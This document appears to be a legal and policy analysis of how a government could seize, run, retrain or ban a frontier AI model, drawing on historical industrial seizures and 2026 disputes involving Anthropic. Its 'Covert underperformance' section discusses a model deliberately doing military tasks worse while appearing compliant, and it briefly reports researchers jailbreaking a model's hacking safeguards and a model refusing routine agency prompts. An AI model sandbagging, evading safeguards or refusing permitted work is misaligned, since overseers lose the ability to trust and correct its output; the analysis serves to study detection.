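| Property | Legal power | Dates | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial radio stations | Radio Act of 1912 | April 1917 to early 1920 | The Navy | The Navy used the stations it needed and closed others |
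| Railways | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | December 28, 1917, to March 1, 1920 | A new federal agency, mostly with existing staff | Higher wages and new operating practices |
| Telegraph and telephone lines | Joint resolution of July 1918 | July 1918 to July 31, 1919 | The Post Office, through company managers | An end to discrimination against union members |
| Smith & Wesson, gun maker | Disputed | September 13, 1918, to January 31, 1919 | A government corporation | An end to discrimination against union members |
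| Montgomery Ward, Chicago | War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, plus claimed constitutional powers | April 26 to May 9, 1944 | The Commerce Department | An expired union contract stayed in force until a vote |
| Montgomery Ward, nine cities | War Labor Disputes Act and the 1940 draft law | December 1944 to October 18, 1945 | The Army | The Army imposed union terms, which the company later dropped |
| Steel mills | None | April 8 to June 2, 1952 | Company presidents, under the Commerce Department | The Supreme Court ended the seizure |

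During the First World War the government also took buildings from some companies for others to use. According to the Supreme Court's appendix, the War Department requisitioned a carpet factory in Lowell, Massachusetts, for a cartridge maker, and three properties in Hoboken, New Jersey, for Remington. It took over a struggling gun factory in Connecticut and gave it to the American Can Company to run. The modern equivalent would be to take a data center from an unwilling developer and let a willing one use the chips. That would give the government computing power but not the first developer's model.

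Two seizures from September 1918 more closely resemble the case of an AI developer that refuses an order. The government seized the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company of Pennsylvania and the Mosler Safe Company of Ohio because each had failed to fill a compulsory order. It held the first for less than three months and the second for about five. Frankfurter's list doesn't give the reasons they failed or record whether the seizures produced the missing goods. Both companies were ordinary manufacturers, so another operator could probably have used their machines.

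The government seized Smith & Wesson's plant for a different offense. The company had refused to accept a War Labor Board decision, according to a newspaper dispatch of the time preserved by Papers Past. Officials disagreed for decades about whether any statute allowed the seizure. In 1944 Attorney General Francis Biddle argued that none did, because he wanted a precedent for a president acting on his own authority. Frankfurter answered in a footnote to the Supreme Court ruling that the officers who took the plant had believed they were acting under a statute.

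### Why seizure suited labor disputes

In *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, Waxman and Weitzman (2020) count more than four dozen seizures in labor disputes during the Second World War alone. A seizure gave both sides of a strike a way to back down. The strikers could return to work for the government instead of the company, and the company could accept new terms under protest. The managers usually did not object to making the product, so the government could leave them in charge. Some seizures ended within days. The government held a Cleveland electricity company from January 13 to 15, 1945.

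Seizures tended to last longer when management was the obstacle. The government took the S. A. Woods Machine Company of Boston in August 1942 and kept it for three years, although the Supreme Court's appendix records no strike there. It held Hughes Tool in Houston for almost a year, also without a strike. There were exceptions, including a Brooklyn ironworks that the government held for 19 days. But a dispute with an AI developer's management would more closely resemble the long cases, and leaving the managers in charge would make little sense if they were the ones refusing.

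The wartime government also had ways to keep skilled workers in their jobs. In 1918, President Wilson told striking machinists in Connecticut that they would lose their exemptions from military service if they didn't return to work. After seizing San Francisco machine shops in 1944, the government canceled workers' draft deferments and gasoline rations. The United States has no draft today, and an AI researcher who resigned after a seizure could find another job quickly.

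### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward was a mail-order and retail company with 78,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, hated unions and President Roosevelt's economic program. After he refused to renew a union contract at a Chicago warehouse, the workers went on strike on April 12, 1944. The War Labor Disputes Act let the president seize facilities equipped to make or mine goods useful to the war effort, and Avery's lawyers argued that a retailer did neither.

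Biddle replied that Montgomery Ward had itself told officials it was essential to the war effort when it wanted priority access to scarce goods. The company had received tens of thousands of priority ratings. An AI developer that advertises its importance to national security would give the government similar evidence.

Soldiers carried Avery out of his office on April 27, and photographs appeared on front pages across the country. About 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake, according to a Gallup poll that Waxman and Weitzman cite. Avery kept managing most of the business by telephone. The government gave up the Chicago headquarters within two weeks. But the War Department had been running one of the company's factories in Springfield, Illinois, since May, according to Roosevelt's statement on the second seizure, published by The American Presidency Project.

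In December, after another strike, the Army seized the company's operations in nine cities. Time's *The Army's Here Again* reported that Roosevelt also ordered the company to pay back wages to 17 percent of its employees and sign a union contract. The government then sued the company and sixteen of its officers to establish that the seizure was legal. It lost in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (*United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, 1945) but won on appeal, because the appeals court read "production" to include handling and transporting goods. The Supreme Court never decided the question, because the Army returned the property in October 1945 and the case became moot. Avery promptly canceled the union terms the Army had imposed, according to Time's *experiment querulous*.

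Soldiers took the building in two days, but the company went back to its old policy as soon as they left. If a government seized an AI developer to change its policy on military uses, the developer could also go back to its old policy once the government gave up control, unless the government kept something, such as a copy of the weights.

### The steel mills and Justice Jackson's three categories

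A national steel strike was due to begin on April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before it started, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the United States, and the order let the companies continue paying dividends. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three on June 2, 55 days after his order. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

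Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion found no authority for the seizure in either a statute or the Constitution. Courts have relied more on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will find it hard to win.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight" where the result may depend on events more than legal theory.
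3. If Congress has expressed or implied its opposition, the president's power is at its weakest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. He wrote that Congress "has not left seizure of private property an open field." It had provided separate procedures for plants that disobeyed government orders, for condemning property, and for strikes that endangered the economy. In 1947 it had also rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants during strikes.

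Truman had ignored procedures that might have worked. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him place orders for military goods and take a plant that "refuses or fails" to fill them. Justice Tom Clark pointed out that the word "fails" made this law broader than earlier laws like it. A plant closed by a strike might therefore have qualified, even if its owner was willing to fill the order. The Defense Production Act then also let the government requisition property, but the government told the Court that this procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Truman could also have asked a judge to suspend the strike for up to 80 days.

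A president who seized an AI developer without a statute would argue that the case belongs in the second category because Congress has never addressed AI companies. The developer would argue that it belongs in the third because Congress has set conditions for seizing industrial property and the president would be avoiding them. The developer's argument seems stronger. But Clark and Justice Harold Burton did not rule out a president acting alone in a graver emergency. Burton's example was an imminent invasion, which is far more urgent than a dispute over a model's terms of use.

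### The seizure powers that survive

The law that Clark described is still in force, now as Section 3816 of Title 50. It has no expiry date and does not require a war. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, a seizure would proceed as follows:

1. The president determines that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission.
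2. If the order is worth more than $25 million, he notifies the armed services committees and waits for 60 days of congressional session.
3. An agency places the order with a company capable of filling it, and tells the company which law it is using.
4. If the company doesn't give the order the required priority, or fails to deliver the right goods on time and at the set price, the president may take "any plant, mine, or other facility" of the company and operate it to produce them.

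Anyone who willfully refuses commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine, a harsher penalty than the one for disobeying a priority order under the Defense Production Act.

The waiting period would make the law slow to use against a large developer. An order as large as Anthropic's Pentagon agreement would far exceed the $25 million threshold. The statute also lets either house of Congress block the order during the waiting period. The Supreme Court ruled such one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but a court might well uphold the notice and waiting requirements.

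Section 3816 could also matter if the Defense Production Act expires on December 11. Under an executive order reproduced by CustomsMobile, the rules for the act's priority orders also implement Section 3816 where appropriate. The Pentagon could therefore argue that it can still place priority orders for military goods during a lapse. But Section 3816 does not mention services, and developers usually sell access to a model as a service.

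The other surviving powers mostly depend on war or an emergency. The *Industrial mobilization* section of the U.S. Code lets the president order necessary products and seize manufacturing plants in wartime or when war is imminent. A 1917 law covers factories that make ships and war material. The Communications Act lets the president take over radio stations and communication lines in some emergencies. That might give the president control of a data center's network connections, but it would be a weak legal basis for taking a model. The Defense Production Act's requisition power, which Truman declined to use, expired in 1953.

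### Whether weights are "articles or materials"

The government would first point out that weights have a physical form. A developer stores them on drives and can deliver a copy on one, much as a factory delivers a machine part. A data center could count as a "facility," and training as "production." The appeals court in the Montgomery Ward case read "production" broadly when the country was at war.

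The developer could rely on *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant material things and did not include digital data sent electronically. The court was interpreting a different statute, but it relied partly on the word's ordinary meaning. Congress wrote Section 3816 in 1948 with plants and mines in mind, and gave steel its own subsection. It had already written a broader seizure law in 1917, a statute on coal that let the president take a producer's "plant, business, and all appurtenances." Section 3816 mentions only the plant, mine or other facility.

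The word "exclusively" is another difficulty. The Pentagon could argue that Congress had authorized the purchase of its own copy of the weights exclusively for the armed forces, because only they would use that copy. This argument is harder to make for a commercial model that millions of people use, and it would fail for a civilian agency such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Even if the government won on all these points, the law authorizes it to take possession of a facility "of such person," meaning the company that refused the order. If a cloud company owns the building and machines that hold the weights, the government might need a separate order against that company, which may not have refused any order.

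The government's best case under Section 3816 is an order for a finished copy of the weights, because it already exists and can be delivered on a drive. But the law's text and history favor the developer. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding weights to the list.

### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation," even temporarily. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that only Congress could authorize a seizure, because only Congress could raise the money to pay for it. Section 3816 provides for "fair and just compensation" as rent for a seized facility, but it doesn't specify how to value a company whose main asset is a file of model weights.

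Courts normally award the market value of the property taken but nothing for the owner's lost business, because an owner who loses a building can usually reopen elsewhere. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, for more than three years during the Second World War. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. It asked to be paid for its "trade routes," which the Court defined as its customer lists and its continuing hold on those customers' business.

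The Supreme Court held that the government had effectively taken the routes for as long as it occupied the plant. The government therefore owed what a buyer would have paid to use them temporarily, in addition to rent for the building and machines. The Court told the lower court to consider any evidence that would have convinced such a buyer of the routes' value. But it capped the award for the routes at the value of temporary control, so a company might not recover everything it lost if customers never came back.

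In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that disclosing them can be a taking because a secret loses its value once others know it. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had objected to a law that let regulators disclose its test data and use them when assessing rivals' products. The company could claim compensation for data it had submitted when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules. It could not block the use of its data in advance, because it could sue for compensation afterwards. A court might similarly award an AI developer money for its model weights but refuse to stop a lawful taking.

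The amount the government would owe could vary enormously depending on what it took. The following estimates use investors' $380 billion valuation of Anthropic in February 2026 and the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, $100 million a year. The other figures are assumptions: a fair annual rent of 10 percent of value, $20 billion of company-owned hardware, and model weights worth half the company's value.

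| What the government takes | Calculation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| A secret copy of the weights, for military use only | Lost Pentagon fees | $100 million a year |
| The hardware for six months | $20 billion × 10% × ½ | $1 billion |
| The whole business for six months | $380 billion × 10% × ½ | $19 billion |
| The weights, which then leak to the public | $380 billion × ½ | $190 billion |
| The whole company, permanently | February valuation | $380 billion |

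The laundry ruling accounts for most of the difference between $1 billion and $19 billion, because it requires the government to pay for the use of the business as well as the machines. The company might also lose a fifth of its value, or $76 billion, if customers switched to rivals during the seizure and stayed with them. The cap on payments for temporary control might prevent the company from recovering much of that loss. The February valuation is probably too low for a seizure late in the year, because Anthropic grew quickly during 2026.

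Taking a copy of the weights, as in the first row, costs little because the developer keeps its own copy and can go on selling access. Compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. The government might owe more than the lost fees if a buyer would have paid more for permanent possession of the weights. Taking a copy would cost far less than taking the company if officials could keep the copy secure, but if it leaked, the government could face a claim hundreds of times larger than the original contract.

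The government would not have to compensate everyone the seizure hurt. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer had a valuable contract for steel, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. Businesses that had built products on a seized model could also go uncompensated.

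### Patents and published knowledge

Under Section 1498 of Title 28, the government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission or let a contractor make it on the government's behalf. Officials don't have to seize a factory, prove an emergency or negotiate first. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but can't get an injunction to stop the work.

This power works because a patent must publicly describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so a competent manufacturer needs little from the owner except permission. In 1917, disputes over the Wright and Curtiss patents were discouraging companies from building aircraft. Congress gave officials money to buy or condemn the key patents. The manufacturers then agreed to a pool that let members use one another's patents for a flat fee of $200 per plane, most of which went to the two main patent holders.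 The other companies already had workshops and engineers, and the agreement removed the main legal obstacle.

The same threat lowered a drug's price in 2001. After letters containing anthrax killed several Americans, the government wanted a large stockpile of Cipro, Bayer's patented antibiotic. Health Secretary Tommy Thompson threatened to seek generic versions from other companies. Within days, Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents. The threat was credible because generic manufacturers already knew how to make the drug. Thompson never had to use Section 1498, and Bayer remained the supplier.

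A license to use Claude would not by itself give the government the model. Anthropic does not publish the weights, and no engineer could reconstruct them from a patent or a research paper. Another developer with permission to use all of Anthropic's patents would still have to train its own model. Section 1498 covers copyrights as well as patents, but it doesn't mention trade secrets or require an owner to hand over a secret file.

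Permission to use the model would matter more if the government already had a copy. If Anthropic ended its contract, officials might persuade the cloud host that runs Claude Gov to keep running the model, and argue that Anthropic could sue only for money. Section 1498 would support that argument for patents and copyrights, and the Monsanto ruling would support it for trade secrets if a statute authorized the taking. The government could then avoid seizing Anthropic's offices or servers, but it would still have to keep the model useful without the company's help.

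## Running an AI system without its developer

A government that has taken a copy of a model's weights under one of the surviving seizure laws could probably keep that version running for a long time without the developer's help. Changing it would take skills that few people outside the developer have, and producing a successor would mean training a new model.

### How the Pentagon ran Claude Gov

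The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The best public account of the arrangement is the August ruling for Anthropic by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's role in deployment was to give the model to the department or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic could not control the model or read officials' prompts, so it could rely only on the contract to enforce its usage policy.

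A deployed model's weights stay fixed until somebody replaces them, although Michael's memorandum had also warned of "drift," in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. According to S&P Global, the government's lawyer did not dispute at a March 24 hearing that Anthropic had no way to alter a deployed model. The government also conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update one without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way. Its lawyers later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern."

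A seized copy of Claude Gov should therefore work as well after the seizure as before. But the D.C. Circuit said, in a passage Bot Mutiny quotes, that the Pentagon needs new versions, and officials who seized the weights would still depend on Anthropic for those.

### Chips, software and tools

Grogan (2026) is right that no vendor can withdraw a copy of the weights that a government already holds, but weights are only one part of a working system. *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, his paper, is more optimistic about what a state gains and argues that a government with the weights "commands the capability on its own terms."

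To run a model itself, a government needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has disclosed that its V3 model has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least nine chips to hold the weights, plus memory for users' requests. An agency with thousands of users would run many copies.

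The chips also have to suit the software. Grogan notes that Amazon makes one line of chips for training models and another for running them, and that Nvidia's chips differ from both. Code written for one company's chips generally won't run on another's without changes. If officials moved a copy of the model to different hardware, engineers might have to rewrite much of the serving software, which splits the model across chips and schedules users' requests. Mistakes in that software can make answers slow or subtly wrong.

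Money is a smaller obstacle. At Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview, an agency that sent the model a billion tokens a day and received 200 million back would pay about $18 million a year, less than a fifth of the yearly maximum under the Pentagon agreement. A government running its own copy would not have to pay any profit margin included in those prices.

A model that only answers questions needs little more than this. One that carries out tasks on its own also needs tools, such as databases to search and a secure place to run code, plus software that returns the results in the format the model learned in training. Grogan writes that intelligence is "increasingly a property of the system, not the model," so the weights alone are less valuable than his argument about state control implies. Defense contractors have already built Claude into some products they sell to the government, so officials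 wouldn't have to start from nothing.

### Testing and security

The government is better prepared to evaluate a model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon already tested each new version of Claude Gov before operational use, and Anthropic neither performed nor supervised those tests. But Anthropic did respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. After a seizure, testers who found a strange result would have to work out the cause without Anthropic's help.

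Security would get harder. Nobody can recall a leaked copy of the model, and the government could owe the developer an enormous sum if one got out. Officials would have to control who can copy the model. They would also have to watch how their own employees use it, because Claude Gov's built-in monitor records risk scores but can't intervene. Bringing in a new operator could also take a long time, since the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified work.

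### What the government could order from a cloud host

The table separates what a cloud company could supply under a government order from what depends on particular people.

| Need | Could the government order it from a cloud host? | Dependence on people who can resign |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Yes, because hosts sell computing capacity every day | Low |
| Serving software | Probably, if the host already runs the model | High if engineers must adapt it to new chips |
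| Tools | Yes for standard ones, but contractors control many others | Moderate |
| Evaluation | In part, because hosts already test new versions | High for explaining unexpected results |
| Security | Yes for access controls and protected data centers | Moderate, since cleared staff are hard to replace |
| Knowledge of how the developer trained the model | No, because the host doesn't have it | Very high |

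A priority order for computing capacity would be an ordinary use of the Defense Production Act, as long as the act remains in force. The host might object that its contract with the developer forbids it to run the model without permission. But the act bars damages for complying with an order, which could protect the host if the developer sued for breach of contract. An order to write new serving software for a model the host had never run would be much closer to compelled modification.

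The host may also have a financial interest in the developer. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was valued at $60.6 billion in February 2026, according to Grogan. Helping the government run a seized copy of Claude could reduce the value of that stake, so Amazon would have reason to do only what the order required.

### Staff who know the system

The Defense Production Act does not let the government force an engineer to stay at a company. If engineers resigned, the harm might be small at first, because a host's staff can keep an unchanged model running. The harm would grow once something went wrong or officials wanted changes.

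When the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic helped fix the problem. Without Anthropic, the agency would have had to rely on a host that didn't train the model and might not know why it refused. A developer's researchers know which training data produced a behavior and which earlier fixes failed, but they rarely write all of this down.

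Officials could try to hire from rival developers. S&P Global reported that dozens of researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Anthropic in a court brief, which suggests that recruiters would meet some resistance in a field with few qualified people. The brief doesn't show that these employees would refuse such a job, because they were objecting to the exclusion of a supplier, not to a seizure.

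### How fast a frozen copy ages

A copy that summarizes reports well in April will summarize the same kind of report equally well in December. It still becomes less useful over time, because its knowledge ends with its training data and other people get better models.

At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is nearly true of AI's ability to find security flaws, but it overstates how fast AI's ability to do office work is changing.

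If the Pentagon had seized Claude when its ultimatum expired on February 27, its copy would have been behind Anthropic's newest model at that job within six weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and agencies soon asked whether they could use it.

A seized copy of a model is worth the effort only until open-weight models, which anyone can download, match it. After that, an adversary can get an equally capable model for free. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, still trail the leading closed models by some months, though Grogan wrote in March that open-weight models had already reached the frontier.

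Open-weight models are improving quickly. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among them on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model still scored 81 percent on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

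Suppose free alternatives are eight months behind a leading model, the gap closes steadily, and the government wants the model on the day it appears. The waiting period for a large order under Section 3816 could easily last three calendar months, because it counts only days when Congress is in session. The model would lose more than a third of its lead before officials could load it. If the lead were only four months, the model would lose three quarters of it.

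A frozen copy might keep a real advantage in cyber operations for about six months, though that figure is a rough guess. For drafting, translation or summarizing, an old model could remain good enough much longer.

### Changing the weights

Officials would have to train a model further to remove its refusals or teach it new skills. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Defense Department needs intellectual property rights from contractors so that it can modify and upgrade AI systems with or without the contractors' participation. A lawful seizure might give the government permission to modify a model, but the government would also need people who could do the work.

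An engineer cannot remove a refusal by deleting a line of code, because the refusal comes from the model's training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of general principles, and the D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei's claim that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality." Training of this kind affects how the model handles many different requests. An attempt to weaken one refusal may therefore change others that the new owner wanted to keep, such as the refusal to help make biological weapons.

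Further training can change refusals that a model learned in training, but it adjusts weights that also produce the model's useful answers, so it may make the model less reliable at unrelated work. The new owner can check for this by comparing the original and altered models on tasks that both will attempt. For tasks that the original refused, testers would need new questions and experts able to grade the answers, and would have to repeat the tests after every round of training.

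### Covert underperformance

Testing is even harder if a model sometimes accepts a task but does it worse than it could. Suppose officials trained Claude to stop refusing to select military targets. If whatever had caused the refusals still influenced its work, Claude might select targets badly. A lack of refusals would therefore not prove that the model was working as well as it could.

Suppose the altered model completed 16 percent of the items on a difficult coding test when evaluators described the work as civilian, but only 10 percent when they described it as military. The evaluators would need about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap. They would also have to guess which feature of a military task affected the model's performance, and it is hard to make target selection look harmless without changing the task.

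Even if an agency found a gap, it might not know the cause. Pentagon officials feared that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a future version of Claude, but a gap could also be an accident of the original training or a result of the government's own changes. An agency with only the finished weights would have no versions from earlier in the developer's training to compare, and might wrongly accuse the developer of sabotage.

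## Forbidding release and export

A government that can't run or retrain a model without its developer can still forbid the developer to sell it. The Commerce Department used export law to do this to Anthropic in June 2026, three days after the company released its most capable models. The order took effect faster than any other measure the government had tried against an AI developer, but a sales ban is most useful against a company that wants to sell.

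### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards against hacking with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. An administration official said the government asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

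Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before either model could go to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. That covered a bank in Toronto, a French engineer on a work visa in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

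Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a limited way around the safeguards) did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

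If that is right, the ban took little away from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and it tested only the technique in the report, not what a better one might unlock. The official who spoke to Axios gave a different reason for the ban, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

### How access returned

Anthropic's staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)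 reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable remained offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after almost 19 days offline.

Allied users had no part in these talks. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The June 26 exemption gave American infrastructure operators Mythos back, while their European counterparts kept waiting. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands responded by calling access to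 frontier models critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in private that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

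1. Section 4817 of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground concerns particular countries, yet the order covered citizens of every country. The first ground comes with procedural duties. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in Section 4817. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that there had been no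 interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model, only its answers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks this power.

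Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers distillation, the department's likely answer. A rival lab can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, so access might eventually transfer the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct its source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

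The department had a better case for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and exempted open-weight models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled innovation.

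No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable and sued on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Why a ban is easier to enforce than an order to supply

Lutnick's order had its full effect within hours. By contrast, a company has weeks just to answer an ordinary priority order, and a dispute over retraining could last for months.

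A ban only requires a company to stop doing something. A few employees can switch a model off, even if the researchers who built it are reluctant or have resigned. An official who suspects a violation can send the model a prompt and see whether it answers, without having to judge the quality of the company's work. An order to retrain a model is harder to check, because an official who receives a badly retrained model may never learn that a better one was possible.

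A ban works best when it is total and covers a public product. Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners' use of Fable, but Anthropic didn't have the identity checks needed to separate them from Americans, so the partial ban became a total one. Violations are harder to detect if a developer keeps using a banned model internally. A ban comes too late for open weights that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies.

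### What the ban gained for the government

A ban can threaten far more revenue than a canceled contract. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, or roughly $127 million a day. A ban on all its models would have cost it more in two days than its Pentagon agreement was worth over two years. The June order covered only two new models, and many customers could go back to older ones, so the actual loss was much smaller. But Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and a ban with no end date is hard to explain to investors.

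The company quickly trained a new misuse classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding work. It promised designated agencies earlier access to important new models, along with technical staff and computing time for testing. In his final letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick said Anthropic would also work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models.

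If the government had ordered a new classifier, it would have faced all the objections to compelled modification. Instead, it banned the product and let Anthropic decide what changes to offer. The concessions were fairly easy for Anthropic to make, though, because it already wanted Fable to resist hackers, and some of its promises extended testing work it had done with the government for nearly two years.

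The Pentagon could not easily have used a ban to get Claude without its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department justified its order on the grounds that the models were dangerous. An offer to lift the ban in return for fewer restrictions would undercut that justification and give a judge strong evidence that the ban was a punishment.

A ban on releasing a model is useless against a developer that already withholds it from everyone. When Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, an order forbidding their release would have had no effect. Officials could threaten to restrict the products still on sale, but they would need a legal ground for each restriction, and government agencies use those products too. The National Security Agency had been testing Mythos and lost access in June with everyone else, according to Politis' *US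 Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

The order probably had more influence on companies with models ready to launch. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers." An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Asked in July how he would get the next company to take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal," which gives them less reason to think of the system as voluntary.

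### Secrecy orders on inventions

The United States has restricted private knowledge for much longer through the patent system. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who violates it can lose the right to a patent and face two years in prison. Just over 6,000 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to Patent Office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists.

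Unlike export law, the act provides for compensation. An inventor whose application would otherwise have succeeded can claim for the damage the order caused and for any use the government made of the invention. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The damage is hard to prove because the order stops the inventor from finding out what customers would have paid.

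These orders would do little to control an AI model, because they apply to patent applications, and a developer that keeps its weights as a trade secret never files one. The compensation rule is more relevant, because Congress could attach a similar rule to a ban on releasing a model. Officials would then have to weigh the cost of a long ban.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on two privately developed encryption devices, then withdrew both within months after the inventors protested publicly. Export controls on encryption lasted much longer. Until 1996 the government listed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department license to sell it abroad. Many companies exported a weak version instead, with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers of the time to try one by one. In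 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in about eight days.

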